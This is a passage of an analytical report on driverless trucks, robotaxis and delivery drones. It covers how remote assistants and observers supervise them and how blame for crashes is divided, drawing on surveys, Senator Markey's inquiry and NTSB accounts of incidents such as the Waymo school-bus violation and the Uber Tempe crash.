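The case in the third row is closest to a remote supervisor with a stop button. Adding a human monitor lowered the rating of the car or its maker by 11 points in one study and 16 in the other, even though the machine made the same error. Awad and Levine worry that juries might therefore be too lenient towards faulty automation, and suggest that national safety rules may work better than leaving standards to the courts. For a fleet operator, these results mean that a supervisor with little chance of preventing a crash could still draw blame away from the software, as in Elish's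 moral crumple zone.

The size of this bias is uncertain. The gap between human and machine was 3.6 points in the third study, where the drivers had to choose between hitting one pedestrian and hitting five, 10.7 in the fourth, and only 2.6 in the fifth, the largest study, with 2,000 people. Even in the early studies, the car and its maker still received most of the blame they would have received without a human. An earlier version of the work, *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2018), found that participants considered the human and the machine equally competent, so lower expectations of the machine do not explain the gap.

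### Less involved humans, and vehicles with nobody aboard

People may blame a human who had no duty to watch the vehicle. In *Blame of crash causation across varying levels of vehicle automation* (2019), 37.4% of the undergraduates surveyed blamed the driver when the car was fully automated. Awad and colleagues also found that participants put some blame on the human in a fully automated car, although that person had no part in its decisions.

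Other experiments show that blame shifts away from people who are less involved. McManus, Mesick and Rutchick compared harm by human drivers with identical harm by autonomous vehicles. Participants put more blame on the manufacturer and the technology company's executives when the human was less involved or did not know about the programming that led to the harm. The World Economic Forum's *We blame robots for work accidents when they're autonomous* (2019) describes an experiment in which 164 people read about workplace accidents. They usually blamed the human if the human was operating the robot, but blamed the robot if it was autonomous and the human was only monitoring it.

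That last result seems to conflict with Awad and Levine's, possibly because their stories made clear that the monitor should have stepped in. Someone who reads only that a worker was "monitoring" a robot may not assume she made a mistake. How strongly people blame a remote supervisor could therefore depend on how a lawyer or journalist describes her job.

No published vignette experiment appears to have tested a remote operator or an empty vehicle. The existing studies are an imperfect substitute because the human in them is usually a private driver, whose interests are separate from the manufacturer's. A remote supervisor, by contrast, works for the fleet operator or its contractor. If jurors shift blame from the van's software to the supervisor, her employer may still have to pay through vicarious liability. The shift would matter more if the developer, fleet operator and contractor were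 separate businesses.

Koopman's streetcar example could be the basis for a better experiment. Researchers could show people the same crash and the same wrong answer about the traffic light, but vary whether the worker sits in the cab or a call centre, whether she watches all the time, and whether the company calls her a driver or an assistant. If changing only the title reduced blame, that would be evidence that companies can influence public judgement by renaming the job. Participants should also be able to blame the manager who set the time limit, since a choice between "human" and "machine" leaves out that option.

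### Why blame is not the same as fault

Even a perfect survey would show only whom people blame. Suppose 80% of participants blamed an assistant for a crash with a cyclist whom her display had hidden. Their answers would give her good reason to fear a jury, and perhaps give lawmakers good reason to protect her, but she still could not have seen the cyclist.

In an online experiment with 250 people, reported in TU Delft's *Drivers of automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, participants mainly blamed the drivers of partly automated cars for crashes, even though they recognised that automation had made the drivers less able to avoid them. The researchers call the difference between the blame people assign and the blame a driver deserves a "culpability gap". They argue that responsibility should match a person's ability to control the vehicle, and that distraction should reduce the driver's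 blame because automation makes distraction predictable.

The argument about distraction goes too far if it excuses every supervisor who looks away. A worker who watches a film while remotely driving one truck has chosen not to use the control she has. The argument is much stronger for a worker who loses concentration in the sixth hour of watching vehicles that almost never need her help, particularly if her employer knew this was likely.

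Public opinion has some authority in negligence cases, because a jury may have to decide what a reasonably careful person would have done. But jurors hear witnesses, see evidence and receive instructions on the law, while survey participants react to a few sentences about an invented crash. A jury deciding whether an assistant was careless would need to know what her screen showed, how long she had to answer and how many other vehicles she was handling.

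## How driverless fleets are supervised in practice

Companies rarely publish how many vehicles each remote assistant handles or how long the assistant has to respond. The fullest public account comes from an inquiry by US senator Edward Markey, who in February 2026 sent 14 questions about remote assistants to seven developers: Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. Only Aurora's reply is about freight. Markey did not write to any company that runs sidewalk robots, delivery drones or China's small delivery vans, so the inquiry does not cover the vehicles whose operators have the least to spend on supervising each trip.

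### Truck assistants who cannot drive

Aurora's remote assistants are employees based in Coppell, Texas, and Pittsburgh. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, compares them to the dispatchers who advise human truckers. The assistants respond when a truck signals for help, for example at an unusual road closure. They cannot steer, brake or accelerate the truck, and its software follows a suggestion only if it can find a safe way to do so.

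Aurora also requires its trucks to stay safe if nobody answers, for example by pulling off the motorway. This is stricter than promising to answer quickly, because it also covers a failed data link or an overloaded control room. But Aurora sets this requirement itself, and Interiano gives no test results. Leaving out remote controls also improves security, because an intruder who breaks into the system has no such controls with which to drive the truck.

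The assistants work 12-hour day or night shifts, four days one week and three the next. That averages 42 hours a week, so staffing one desk around the clock takes four people, not counting cover for holidays and sick leave. Twelve hours is a long time to stay ready for requests that may not come, and Interiano mentions lunch and other breaks but not how often they come. According to May Mobility's reply, its assistants, who support a passenger service, work about eight hours a day and take a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes worked.

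Aurora's assistants need an ordinary US driving licence, at least five years of driving history and a clean record. Some used to operate the company's trucks and hold commercial licences, but the job does not require one. Aurora records each session under the assistant's user ID, and the recordings could be useful to a lawyer representing an injured cyclist. The company also carries out a safety analysis if a truck crashes during a session.

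Nuro, which developed small delivery vehicles, now offers its software to carmakers and passenger services. In its reply, Nuro describes the software as "the only driver and operator of the vehicle" in driverless mode. This is the industry's usual argument about responsibility, and Nuro's wording matters in court. In the same letter, however, Nuro refers to remote assistants "who supervise vehicles in the United States". State law decides who the operator is, regardless of how the company describes these roles.

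Bot Auto, a driverless truck company in Houston, was not part of the inquiry but has publicly committed to using only remote assistants based in the United States. According to The Trucker, these assistants mostly deal with what happens at the scene. They talk to police and emergency crews, confirm the truck's status, and explain what it is carrying and where it is going. They can also switch on its hazard lights and help shut it down when an officer asks.

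An assistant who can help shut down a truck has more direct power than one who can only offer advice, though she is still not driving. Bot Auto's stated reasons for keeping the work in the country are fluent English, knowledge of US traffic law and reliable connections. A major in the Texas state police supported the decision, warning that miscommunication can waste time in an emergency. The commitment covers where the assistants work, but it does not limit how many trucks each of them handles or rule out hiring them through a contractor.

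### The observer in Aurora's cabs

On May 1, 2025, Aurora announced that its trucks were carrying freight in Texas with nobody in the driver's seat, although an observer rode in the back on some trips. Less than three weeks later, Aurora was moving the observer to the driver's seat. In *Updating Our Driverless Operations*, Aurora's chief executive, Urmson (2025), explains that PACCAR, which built the trucks, asked for a person in that seat because the base vehicle contained prototype parts. He maintained that the truck did not need one to operate safely.

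Reports conflict on whether the observer could intervene. Insurance Journal's *Driverless Trucking Firm Aurora Puts Human Back in Driver’s Seat* (2025) reports that the person would be able to "intervene if needed". But in Heavy Duty Trucking's *Why Aurora Put Drivers Back Behind the Wheel of Its Autonomous Trucks* (2025), an Aurora spokesperson said that observers do not operate the truck or intervene in driverless mode. According to the spokesperson, they watch, help get the truck going again after it has pulled over, which at the time it might do because of rain, and "could be in any seat".

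The two accounts may describe different things, since someone with a working brake pedal can presumably press it whatever her instructions are. But if any seat would do, it is hard to see why PACCAR asked for the front one. It may have wanted somebody within reach of the controls in case a prototype part failed, though Urmson does not say so. The arrangement would have put the observer in a difficult position after a crash, because a jury might have seen a person at the wheel who did nothing, even though Aurora had told her not to intervene.

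PACCAR, the maker of the base vehicle, decided where a human would sit in this case, although base vehicle makers are not among the nine candidates for supervising a delivery vehicle. It had influence because Aurora used its trucks, and it had reason to be cautious because anyone hurt when a prototype part failed might sue it for product liability.

The observer cost Aurora little in 2025, when it was running only a handful of driverless trucks, but one observer per truck would be expensive in a large fleet. Aurora's *Fourth Quarter 2025 Shareholder Letter* (2026) forecasts that about 200 trucks would bring in revenue at a rate of $80 million a year, or $400,000 each. The company plans to run trucks for more than 20 hours a day on one sand-hauling route in West Texas. At 20 hours a day, or 7,300 hours a year, an observer paid the $21 an hour that Goodall quotes for truck drivers would cost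 about $153,000, or 38% of the truck's revenue.

Observers also need sleep. Aurora's route between Fort Worth and Phoenix is more than 1,000 miles long, farther than one driver may legally go without a long rest. A truck with a single observer would have to stop while the observer rested or pick up a replacement on the way, losing part of the advantage of not needing a driver.

Investors therefore paid close attention to the removal of observers from the cab. FreightWaves' *Aurora races toward scale with new driverless hardware* quotes Ravi Shanker, an analyst at Morgan Stanley, who called this step "the final significant milestone" in proving the technology ready for commercial use. Aurora had $3 million in revenue in 2025 and forecast $14 million to $16 million for 2026, more than half of it in the last quarter, once trucks without observers were in service. Removing the observer would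 not by itself make the company profitable. In the last quarter of 2025, Aurora spent $155 million on research and development, excluding stock-based pay, and only $6 million on providing the service.

Aurora ended the arrangement by using another manufacturer's trucks. On July 22, 2026, it launched a fleet based on International's LT Series with nobody behind the wheel. According to FreightWaves, PACCAR and Volvo had still not fully approved running their own trucks without an observer. Land Line's *Aurora ramping up its driverless truck production* reports that in late October, Aurora had more than 20 driverless trucks built and about to join the fleet, and expected to have 200 in operation by the end of the year.

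*Aurora Rolls Out Next Generation of Driverless Trucks for Commercial Freight* (Lockridge, 2026) reports that even in the new trucks, a roadside assistance worker may ride in the rear seat on some trips. Aurora says this worker is "not there to drive or to supervise the driving". Transport Topics' *Aurora unveils its second-generation autonomous trucks* (2026) adds that these workers mainly ride on longer routes, where help would presumably take longer to arrive. The worker is effectively an on-board attendant, who cannot prevent a collision but is already there if a tyre bursts. Aurora has to pay the worker for the whole trip.

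Aurora now owns and operates its trucks, so the developer is also the fleet operator. From 2027 it expects customers to buy trucks and manage the operations themselves, a change that may be harder for outsiders to follow. Hirschbach, a haulage firm, has signed a memorandum to buy 500. If Aurora's staff still answer the trucks' requests, a haulage firm will rely on assistants it does not employ. If the firm hires its own assistants, the advice sent to Aurora's software will come from people Aurora did not choose.

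### How passenger fleets compare

Robotaxi companies provide more information about how many assistants a large fleet needs. According to Waymo's reply, about 70 assistants are on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of more than 3,000 cars, or roughly one for every 43 cars. About half work in two cities in the Philippines, where contractors oversee them under Waymo's supervision. The others work in Arizona and Michigan. Only a senior team in the United States deals with collisions, police and towing.

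Waymo's trip figures are more useful for estimating cost. Seventy assistants on duty at all times work a total of 11,760 hours a week, during which the cars complete about 400,000 paid trips. Each trip therefore takes about 1.8 minutes of paid assistant time, including time spent waiting for requests. At the $24 an hour used in the sidewalk robot example, that would cost 71 cents a trip, though employing workers in the Philippines presumably lowers the cost.

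Tesla gives its remote staff the most control. According to Tesla's reply, they can change a robotaxi's path, nudge it a short distance forwards or backwards and, as a last resort, drive it themselves. They may take control only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and cannot drive it faster than 10 mph. Elsewhere in the reply, Tesla says the car must be stationary before they take control. Remote driving is meant to let staff move a badly placed car without waiting for an emergency crew or a Tesla employee to reach it.

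Limited remote driving of this kind might appeal to a delivery fleet operator, because a remote driver who could move a blocked van ten metres would save field workers some trips. But she would have a driver's legal exposure while she moved it. Waymo has a more restricted tool for cars that stop beside the shoulder of a fast road. A specially trained assistant can prompt the car to creep out of the lane at 2 mph with the steering at a fixed angle. As of February 2026, Waymo had used it only in training.

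Two of the smaller companies describe practices relevant to the queueing and responsibility problems. Zoox monitors how busy its assistants are and, when they are overloaded, makes fewer robotaxis available. A delivery fleet could do the same more easily, because most parcels can wait an hour. May Mobility's assistants can approve manoeuvres that may take a vehicle outside its "pre-approved driving behavior". The company stresses that the software must still validate each manoeuvre, but Shi and colleagues thought an assistant needed to keep watching in this situation.

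### What Markey's inquiry found about delay

The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* draws on the seven replies and on follow-up questions to the companies. Its delay figures measure how long a signal takes to travel one way between the vehicle and the assistant. They do not include the time she takes to think. Together with the letters, they give this picture:

| Company | Where the assistants work | Most direct power over a vehicle | One-way delay |
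|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Texas and Pennsylvania | Advice | Not given |
| May Mobility | Michigan | Approve or suggest a manoeuvre | 100–140 ms, 500 ms at worst |
| Motional | Nevada | Suggest a path or direct the car to stop | 300 ms from the car, 80 ms to it |
| Nuro | United States | Limited input to the software | 200 ms |
| Tesla | Texas and California | Drive at up to 10 mph | Not given |
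| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines | Suggest a path or prompt a 2 mph move | 150 ms in the US, 250 ms abroad |
| Zoox | United States | Suggest a path | 333 ms at worst |

Markey's office considers the spread a sign of serious risk, because each company sets its own limit. It compares the figures with the 300 milliseconds from Neumeier's simulator experiment, but that figure was a round-trip delay for people who were steering. The office accepts that no research or federal standard has established how much delay would make remote assistance dangerous.

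The extra delay from using assistants abroad is probably a minor problem for a stopped vehicle. Sending Waymo's video to the Philippines adds 100 milliseconds each way, while the whole exchange, from the car's request to the assistant's answer, takes seconds. A cyclist can ride into view during those seconds wherever the assistant is located. Delay matters more at Tesla, the only one of the seven companies that lets its staff directly control steering and speed, but Tesla gave no delay figure.

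Markey's office also objects that half of Waymo's assistants hold a Philippine driving licence instead of an American one. Waymo replies that it trains them in local road rules. The objection is reasonable for an assistant who decides whether a car may pass a school bus, but weaker for one who checks whether a passenger has left a bag behind. Motional made an exception for a few assistants who could not get a licence because of a physical disability. They may still be able to judge a road scene well, so requiring every assistant to hold a licence could exclude some capable people.

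The companies all claimed that their software would reject dangerous advice. Markey's office doubts this because a Waymo robotaxi passed a stopped school bus after an assistant gave it a wrong answer. The office also argues that a vehicle must depend on its assistants if it pulls over when it loses contact. Such a vehicle does depend on them to finish the trip, but if it can stop safely by itself, it does not depend on them in the same way for safety. The harder cases are when the vehicle has nowhere safe to stop.

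In a March 31 letter, Markey (2026) asked NHTSA to investigate. The letter is more moderate than the report. Markey acknowledges that remote assistants are "not inherently unsafe" and may be an important backup, and mainly wants the government to find out how companies use them.

### What the companies left out

None of the seven companies would disclose how often humans help their vehicles. Without that number, a ratio such as Waymo's is hard to interpret. For example, 1.8 minutes of an assistant's time per trip would cover about five 20-second requests, but the real average could be close to zero. Waymo told Markey that requests per mile have fallen and that its software resolves most of them before anyone answers. A useful disclosure would therefore need separate counts of requests, answers, and answers that changed what the vehicle did.

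Motional came closest to giving a figure. It reported that unusual stationary obstacles fell from about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 to about 6% in a more recent period. The company presents this as progress, and it may well be, but it does not give the total number of interactions. The share could have fallen because the software got better at passing parked lorries, or because assistants received many more requests of other kinds.

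How much a company discloses also depends on who asks. In mid-2025 a columnist in The Irish Times sent basic questions to Waymo, Tesla and Aurora. Only Waymo responded, and it declined to say how many assistants it had. Seven months later it gave a senator a figure, but still withheld the ratio of assistants to vehicles as confidential. Competitors could learn something from that ratio, as Waymo argues, but it could also help a regulator work out whether a fleet could cope with a blackout.

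The existing ratios of vehicles to staff measure different things. Waymo's figure of 43 cars per assistant includes cars that may be parked or charging, and its assistants wait for requests instead of watching the road. In the Coventry experiment, each person had all five vehicles in view at once. China's ratio of three robotaxis per remote safety officer is a legal maximum. Aurora had the lowest ratio, with one observer in each cab, but it said the observers did not supervise the driving. A lawmaker who copied the lowest ratio might therefore require more staff without increasing supervision.

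Delay, licences and location are also only indirect evidence about safety. Markey asked for details of every crash or near miss in which remote assistance played a part. Motional said it had none, but its vehicles typically run with a human supervisor in the car, according to Markey's office. May Mobility and Waymo treated the details as confidential. Aurora did not answer the question and repeated that its assistants do not drive.

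Overall safety records do not supply the missing evidence. Waymo reports 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers over 127 million miles. This is strong evidence about the service as a whole, but it does not separate the assistants' contribution from the software's. Aurora had driven nearly 440,000 driverless miles by the end of June 2026 without a collision that it attributes to its software. That distance is too short to reveal much about rare, deadly crashes, and Aurora covered it before launching the trucks designed to run without an observer.

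Waymo also had TÜV SÜD, a certification company, audit its remote assistance. The auditors visited a control room and confirmed that the work followed the AVSC best practice and met its definition of remote assistance. Such an audit can show that a company trains its staff as it claims to, but not whether the industry's own definition assigns responsibility correctly.

According to the letters, Waymo judges its assistants by correctness and handling time, and Motional by how long they take to connect to a vehicle and resolve a request. If an assistant makes a mistake, Waymo immediately withdraws her certification until she has had more training. These practices may be sensible quality control, but they give assistants a personal reason to worry about both speed and errors in a job that supposedly carries no responsibility for safety.

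### Help from people nobody appointed

Some of the work on a driverless trip has to be done outside the control room. US rules require a trucker who stops on the shoulder of a highway to set out warning triangles, which a truck with no one aboard cannot do. In 2026 the federal truck safety regulator allowed fleets with Level 4 trucks to use flashing beacons on the cab instead. According to Land Line, Aurora says it showed that beacons would probably be at least as safe as triangles. A truckers' association and safety groups opposed the exemption, and the Truck Safety Coalition complained that the industry had released too little information. The truckers have jobs at stake, but the complaint about missing information fits what Markey found.

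People who work along the route take on other jobs. On a call with investors, Aurora (2026) described trials in which truck-stop staff refuel the trucks. These workers are later supposed to "secure, fuel, and release" them. Refueling is ordinary paid work, but releasing a truck could mean just pressing a button or confirming that nobody is standing behind the trailer. A worker who had to make that check would be doing part of a driver's job, and the contract should state who is responsible for any mistakes.

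The same goes for the people at either end of the trip. Aurora has begun driverless deliveries to customers' sites, including a sand mine in West Texas. Without a driver to walk round the trailer, a loader at the mine may be the last person who can notice an open hatch or a flat tyre before the truck joins the motorway. The shipper or the recipient then pays for a check the driver used to do, unless the fleet operator sends someone to do it.

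Police officers have more responsibility when dealing with a driverless truck than with an ordinary one. Bot Auto has offered them training sessions and ride-alongs, and its assistants help to shut a truck down at an officer's direction. The officer has to judge whether it is safe to disable the truck where it stands, a decision she could have discussed in person with a driver. The arrangement works only if she knows whom to call and someone answers. If the assistant can see more than the officer can, the assistant should presumably warn the officer before shutting the truck down.

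Tesla's remote staff respond to requests for help from either the car or its passenger. A driverless grocery van has no passenger, so if its software does not detect that it is blocking someone's drive, a remote assistant who only answers requests may never look at it. Supervision then falls first to the resident who cannot get out, who, like any passer-by, has no training or contract for it.

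## What accident reports show about who answers

When Markey asked about crashes and near misses involving remote assistants, Waymo treated the details as confidential. Federal investigators have since published an account of one assistant's mistake. The assistant was helping an empty robotaxi, so the position was much the same as helping a delivery van.

### One word from Michigan

The account comes from NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the US National Transportation Safety Board. The board investigates accidents and recommends changes, but it is not a regulator. On January 12, 2026, at about 7:55 on a clear morning in Austin, Texas, this happened:

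1. A school bus heading west stopped in the right-hand lane to pick up pupils. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out. The road had no central divider.
2. A Waymo car coming the other way stopped for the bus, the first vehicle to do so.
3. Three cars passed the bus in the lane beside it.
4. The Waymo car sent a prompt to remote assistance: "is this a school bus with active signals?"
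5. A fourth car passed the bus, this time in the lane beside the Waymo car.
6. A remote assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No".
7. The Waymo car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind it followed.

There was no crash. Six vehicles passed the bus, and the other five presumably had drivers who could see it for themselves.

The software was right to stop the car, which could have waited safely until the bus moved off. The assistant's answer led the car to commit a traffic violation instead. Waymo says its software can reject advice, but the software followed this answer.

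The prompt also combined two questions, so "no" could mean that the vehicle was not a school bus or that its signals were off. The answer alone does not show which mistake the assistant made. If the assistant could see the cars driving past, they may have suggested that the signals were off.

The NTSB does not say what was on the assistant's screen, how long the assistant looked at it or how many other requests were waiting. Without those facts, it is hard to tell whether the assistant was careless or more of the fault lay with whoever chose the cameras and the display.

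The NTSB also does not say what happened to the assistant afterwards, though Waymo says it retrains assistants who make mistakes. The investigation may fill some of these gaps, but Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months, which means 2027 at the earliest.

### A ticket for the car's owner

Cameras on Austin's school buses record passing cars. A contractor screens the footage, and if the school district's police find a violation, they mail a citation to the vehicle's registered owner, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* (2026). Waymo owns its cars, so it receives the citations. FOX 7 Austin lists the January 12 incident among 24 violations by Waymo cars since the start of the school year. The police could cite Waymo for that incident without knowing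 that a remote assistant was involved.

This is simple because Waymo is the developer, fleet operator and owner. If a haulage firm bought a truck that used another company's driving system, the haulage firm would receive the citation, even if a contractor's assistant had given the wrong answer.

It is also doubtful how much a citation improves a fleet's driving. Travis Pickford, an assistant chief of the district's police, told FOX 7 Austin that about 98% of people cited in the first semester did not receive a second citation. That figure can't be fairly compared with the 24 violations by Waymo's whole fleet, because its cars meet thousands of school buses a week across the country. But a driver who gets a ticket can change her behaviour the next morning, while a fleet may repeat a mistake until engineers find the cause. Once they find it, they can correct every car.

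### The same violation with a different cause

Some of the earlier violations were caused by software, without any involvement from remote assistants. Waymo explained them in a recall notice, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software was designed to avoid blocking priority vehicles such as buses. After an update released in August 2025, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes drove on because the software classified it as blocking the bus. Waymo linked 12 citations to this behaviour and installed a fix in all 3,067 affected cars in November.

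In footage from a camera on the bus, these violations could look just like the one on January 12, because in each case a car slows or stops for the bus and then drives past it. Only the company's records show whether a person told the car to go. If a car had hit a pupil, the family would have needed those records to know whether to claim for an assistant's negligence or for defective software.

The distinction also matters for prevention, because changing how the software handles blocked buses won't stop an assistant from misreading a picture. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that on November 9, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall to correct the software had worked, since most of the incidents occurred after Waymo said the recall was complete. The agency will look for the causes of these later incidents. Waymo says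 it has received no citations since March 2026.

Blad (2026), in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*, reports that school districts in Austin and Atlanta asked Waymo to offer no rides while children were travelling to and from school. This would prevent violations whatever their cause, but Waymo would lose fares, and a delivery fleet would deliver parcels later.

### After a car hits someone

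A remote assistant was more useful in a collision on January 23, 2026. A Waymo robotaxi hit a girl who ran into the street from behind a double-parked car near her school in Santa Monica, California. Waymo says the robotaxi braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting her. It also says, based on its own model, that an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph.

The girl fell, then walked to the kerb, and reported minor injuries. According to the NTSB, an assistant in Novi called 911 and later directed the car to the side of the road, where it stayed until the police came. The assistant did, from another state, two of the things a driver does at the scene. A crossing guard was also nearby, whose presence would have mattered more if the girl had been unable to get up.

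Moving the car was the riskier of the assistant's two tasks, because someone has to make sure that nobody is under it or in front of it. On October 2, 2023, a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco moved without that check, and no remote assistant had ordered the move. A human driver hit a woman who was crossing the street and threw her into the robotaxi's path. The robotaxi braked but also hit her. Its software then misinterpreted the collision as a side impact. It tried to reach a minimal risk condition by pulling over, which would have been sensible after a different crash, but here it dragged her about 20 feet.

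The human driver fled. Cruise answered for its part of the crash as a company:

- California suspended its permits for driverless cars three weeks later, citing both the safety of the cars and Cruise's misrepresentation of safety information.
- Cruise reportedly paid the woman at least $8 million.
- It agreed to a $1.5 million penalty from NHTSA for incomplete crash reports.
- It accepted a $500,000 criminal fine for giving federal investigators a false report.

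Cruise's chief executive resigned in November 2023, and its owner, General Motors, stopped funding the robotaxi business a year later. Prosecutors brought the criminal case against the company, not a remote worker.

The two federal penalties were for what Cruise left out of its reports, not for dragging the woman. A van driver can report a crash by talking to a police officer, but when nobody is aboard, the company has to report it. The company also holds the video and the logs, so the officer may have to rely on it to explain why the vehicle moved.

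### The operator in the Uber car

In the Uber crash that killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018, the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, received the criminal punishment. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* and the board's full report make it possible to compare what she and the software were doing:

| Seconds before impact | The automated system | Vasquez |
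|---|---|---|
| 6 | Has not yet detected Herzberg | Looks down |
| 5.6 | Detects her, but classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | Keeps changing its classification and does not predict her path correctly | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Recognises an emergency and holds back braking for a second, without an alert | Looking down |
| 1 | Still holding back | Looks up at about this time |
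| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Hands over control | Turns the steering wheel |

The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. It had travelled less than four metres since the alert.

Uber's design left Vasquez as the main safeguard in an emergency. The company had introduced the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms would cause violent braking. If the limited braking Uber allowed could not prevent a collision, the system would not brake hard to lessen the impact. Uber had also switched off the emergency braking that Volvo had built into the car. The software could not identify Herzberg as a pedestrian because its designers had not allowed for people crossing away from a crosswalk, and each time it reclassified her, it discarded its record of her earlier movements.

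Vasquez was a poor safeguard that night. The NTSB calculated that she spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down towards the centre console, and that she looked down 23 times in the three minutes before the crash. A camera inside the car was filming her, so Uber could check whether its operators watched the road, but the board found Uber's oversight of them ineffective.

Less than five months before the crash, Uber had reduced the number of operators in each car from two to one, according to Fortune (2019). A second operator would have cost Uber another wage, but might have watched the road or told Vasquez to. Uber later told investigators that its improved software would have begun to brake more than four seconds before the impact. Uber could have taken either precaution, while Vasquez could control only where she looked.

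The operator still had a great deal of control. NTSB concluded that the probable cause was her failure to monitor the road because of her personal phone, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight and weak safety culture as contributing factors. Newsday (2023) reported a different account from her lawyers, who said a television programme was playing on her personal phone on the passenger seat while she looked at a messaging program for Uber employees on a work phone. If they were right, her job may have drawn her eyes from the road and Uber would deserve more of the blame, although she would still have known that nobody else was watching.

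Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide and declined to charge Uber. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Uber had quickly settled with Herzberg's family, as *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* notes. The company therefore compensated the family, as liability theory recommends, but criminal liability fell on the worker alone. She only partly fits Elish's idea of a moral crumple zone, because she had not been watching the road.

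The Tempe and Austin cases don't show that working remotely protects people from prosecution, because they differ in too many other ways. In Tempe someone died, and a camera had recorded the operator looking away. In Austin nobody was harmed, and investigators have not published what the assistant saw. A better comparison would need a serious injury that followed a remote assistant's wrong answer.

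### Two drones and one crane

Goods were the only thing aboard two Amazon drones that hit the same crane in Tolleson, Arizona, on October 1, 2025. The times come from NTSB Reports' *October 1, 2025 · Amazon Com Services MK30 · N579PA* (2025), an independent website's copy of the official record, and the matching entry for the second drone, NTSB Reports' *October 1, 2025 · Amazon Com Services MK30 · N791PA* (2025):

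| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 5:30 | A mobile crane arrives at a building site, a little over a mile from Amazon's delivery centre |
| 6:58 | Amazon's ground crews scan the area from rooftops and see no obstruction |
| 7:30 to 8:00 | Workers raise the crane |
| 9:47 | The first drone leaves |
| 9:49 | It hits the crane |
| 9:56 | The second drone leaves on the same route |
| 9:58 | It hits the crane |
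| About midday | Amazon's next scan is due |

The ground crews followed the procedure, and no crane was raised at 6:58. The procedure was weak because it allowed about five hours between scans, while workers could put up a crane in half an hour. The drones' planned route was about 200 feet above the ground and the crane reached about 197 feet, so there was almost no margin even if both figures were exact. Someone at Amazon had chosen the scan interval and the flight height. The drones evidently did not detect the boom in time to avoid it.

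The second collision is harder to excuse, because more than seven minutes passed between the first impact and the second drone's departure. The crane operator knew about the danger by then, having felt the first drone hit and stopped work to look at the damage. He may have had no quick way to tell Amazon. But Amazon had its own possible warning, since one of its drones had stopped flying partway through a trip.

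Neither record mentions a remote pilot or anyone else monitoring the flights. Someone may have been watching both drones, and even trying to find out what had happened to the first. The records therefore don't show whether a person missed an alarm, saw it but lacked the authority to stop departures, or never received one. A rule that grounds every drone on a route when one disappears would have prevented the second crash without relying on anyone's attention. It would also delay some deliveries whenever a data link failed.

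Amazon also avoided naming a person in its response. A spokesperson said an internal review had found no problem with the drones or their supporting technology (Shepardson, 2025, *NTSB, FAA to probe crashes of two Amazon delivery drones in Arizona*). Amazon resumed flights two days after the crash, with extra visual checks for obstructions such as cranes. If the technology was sound, the inspections were at fault, which were also Amazon's responsibility. The entries for the two crashes describe damage to the drones but none to the crane's structure, and they mention no fine. Gizmodo cites a report that medical staff examined one person for smoke inhalation.

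### The neighbour's garage

Another drone struck a cable in Waco, Texas, in November 2025, and one hit an apartment building in Richardson, Texas, in February 2026. Ryan reports in *Amazon Drone Crashes Into Texas Apartment Building* that Amazon apologised after the second crash and said it was coordinating repairs. This is a small example of a company paying without a public dispute about which worker or line of code had failed.

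On November 20, 2026, a drone delivered a package to Jim Brennan's home in Huntington Woods, Michigan. As it left, it hit a thin fibre-optic cable, then crashed into and damaged the garage of his neighbour, Logan Coomes, who had not ordered anything. Nobody suggested that ordering the package made Brennan responsible for the crash. Coomes asked what would have happened if his family had been in the yard on a summer night.

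Michael Healander, whose company helps coordinate drone traffic for businesses including Amazon, said that a pilot monitors the drones. Javed's *Amazon delivery drone crashes into Huntington Woods neighborhood after hitting fiber-optic cable* does not report what this pilot could see, how many other drones she was monitoring or whether she could have intervened. A thin cable would be difficult to spot on a video feed, and the drone was only just climbing away. Healander suggested better detection on the aircraft, which is the manufacturer's job. In this case that job falls to Amazon, which both designs and operates the drone.

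The FAA is investigating the Michigan crash (Betz, *Amazon delivery drone crashes onto garage after hitting cable*, 2026), and the NTSB is too (Aviation Week, *Amazon Crash Focuses Attention On Drone Delivery Expansion Plans*, 2026). The investigators may be able to establish what the pilot saw.

Five crashes in 14 months cannot show whether pilots supervise Amazon's drones well. Amazon says it delivers nearly 6,000 packages a day by drone, so crashes are rare, but the five that reached the news may not be all of them. Operators have to report only serious injuries and property damage above $500, excluding damage to the drone itself. When a pilot notices a crane and holds a flight, or a remote assistant correctly tells a car to stay behind a school bus, there is usually no accident to report.

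### Robots, vans and trucks

There is less public information about goods vehicles on the ground. A sidewalk robot is not legally a motor vehicle, so its collisions with pedestrians do not have to appear in the crash reports that US developers of automated cars file with NHTSA. A robot that blocks a wheelchair user's path may cause no physical damage. Such incidents mostly become public when somebody films them, and the video cannot show whether a supervisor was watching, had received a request for help or was busy with another robot. Videos of small delivery vans in China have much the same limitation.

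At least one truck crash is informative, although people were aboard. In April 2022 a truck using the automated driving system of TuSimple, a US developer, swerved across a motorway near Tucson, Arizona, and hit a concrete barrier. The people in the cab had tried to switch the system on without properly restarting it, and it carried out a steering command more than two minutes old. TuSimple attributed the crash to human error. The people in the cab did make a mistake, but the software should have discarded a command that old, and only the developer could have ensured that it did.
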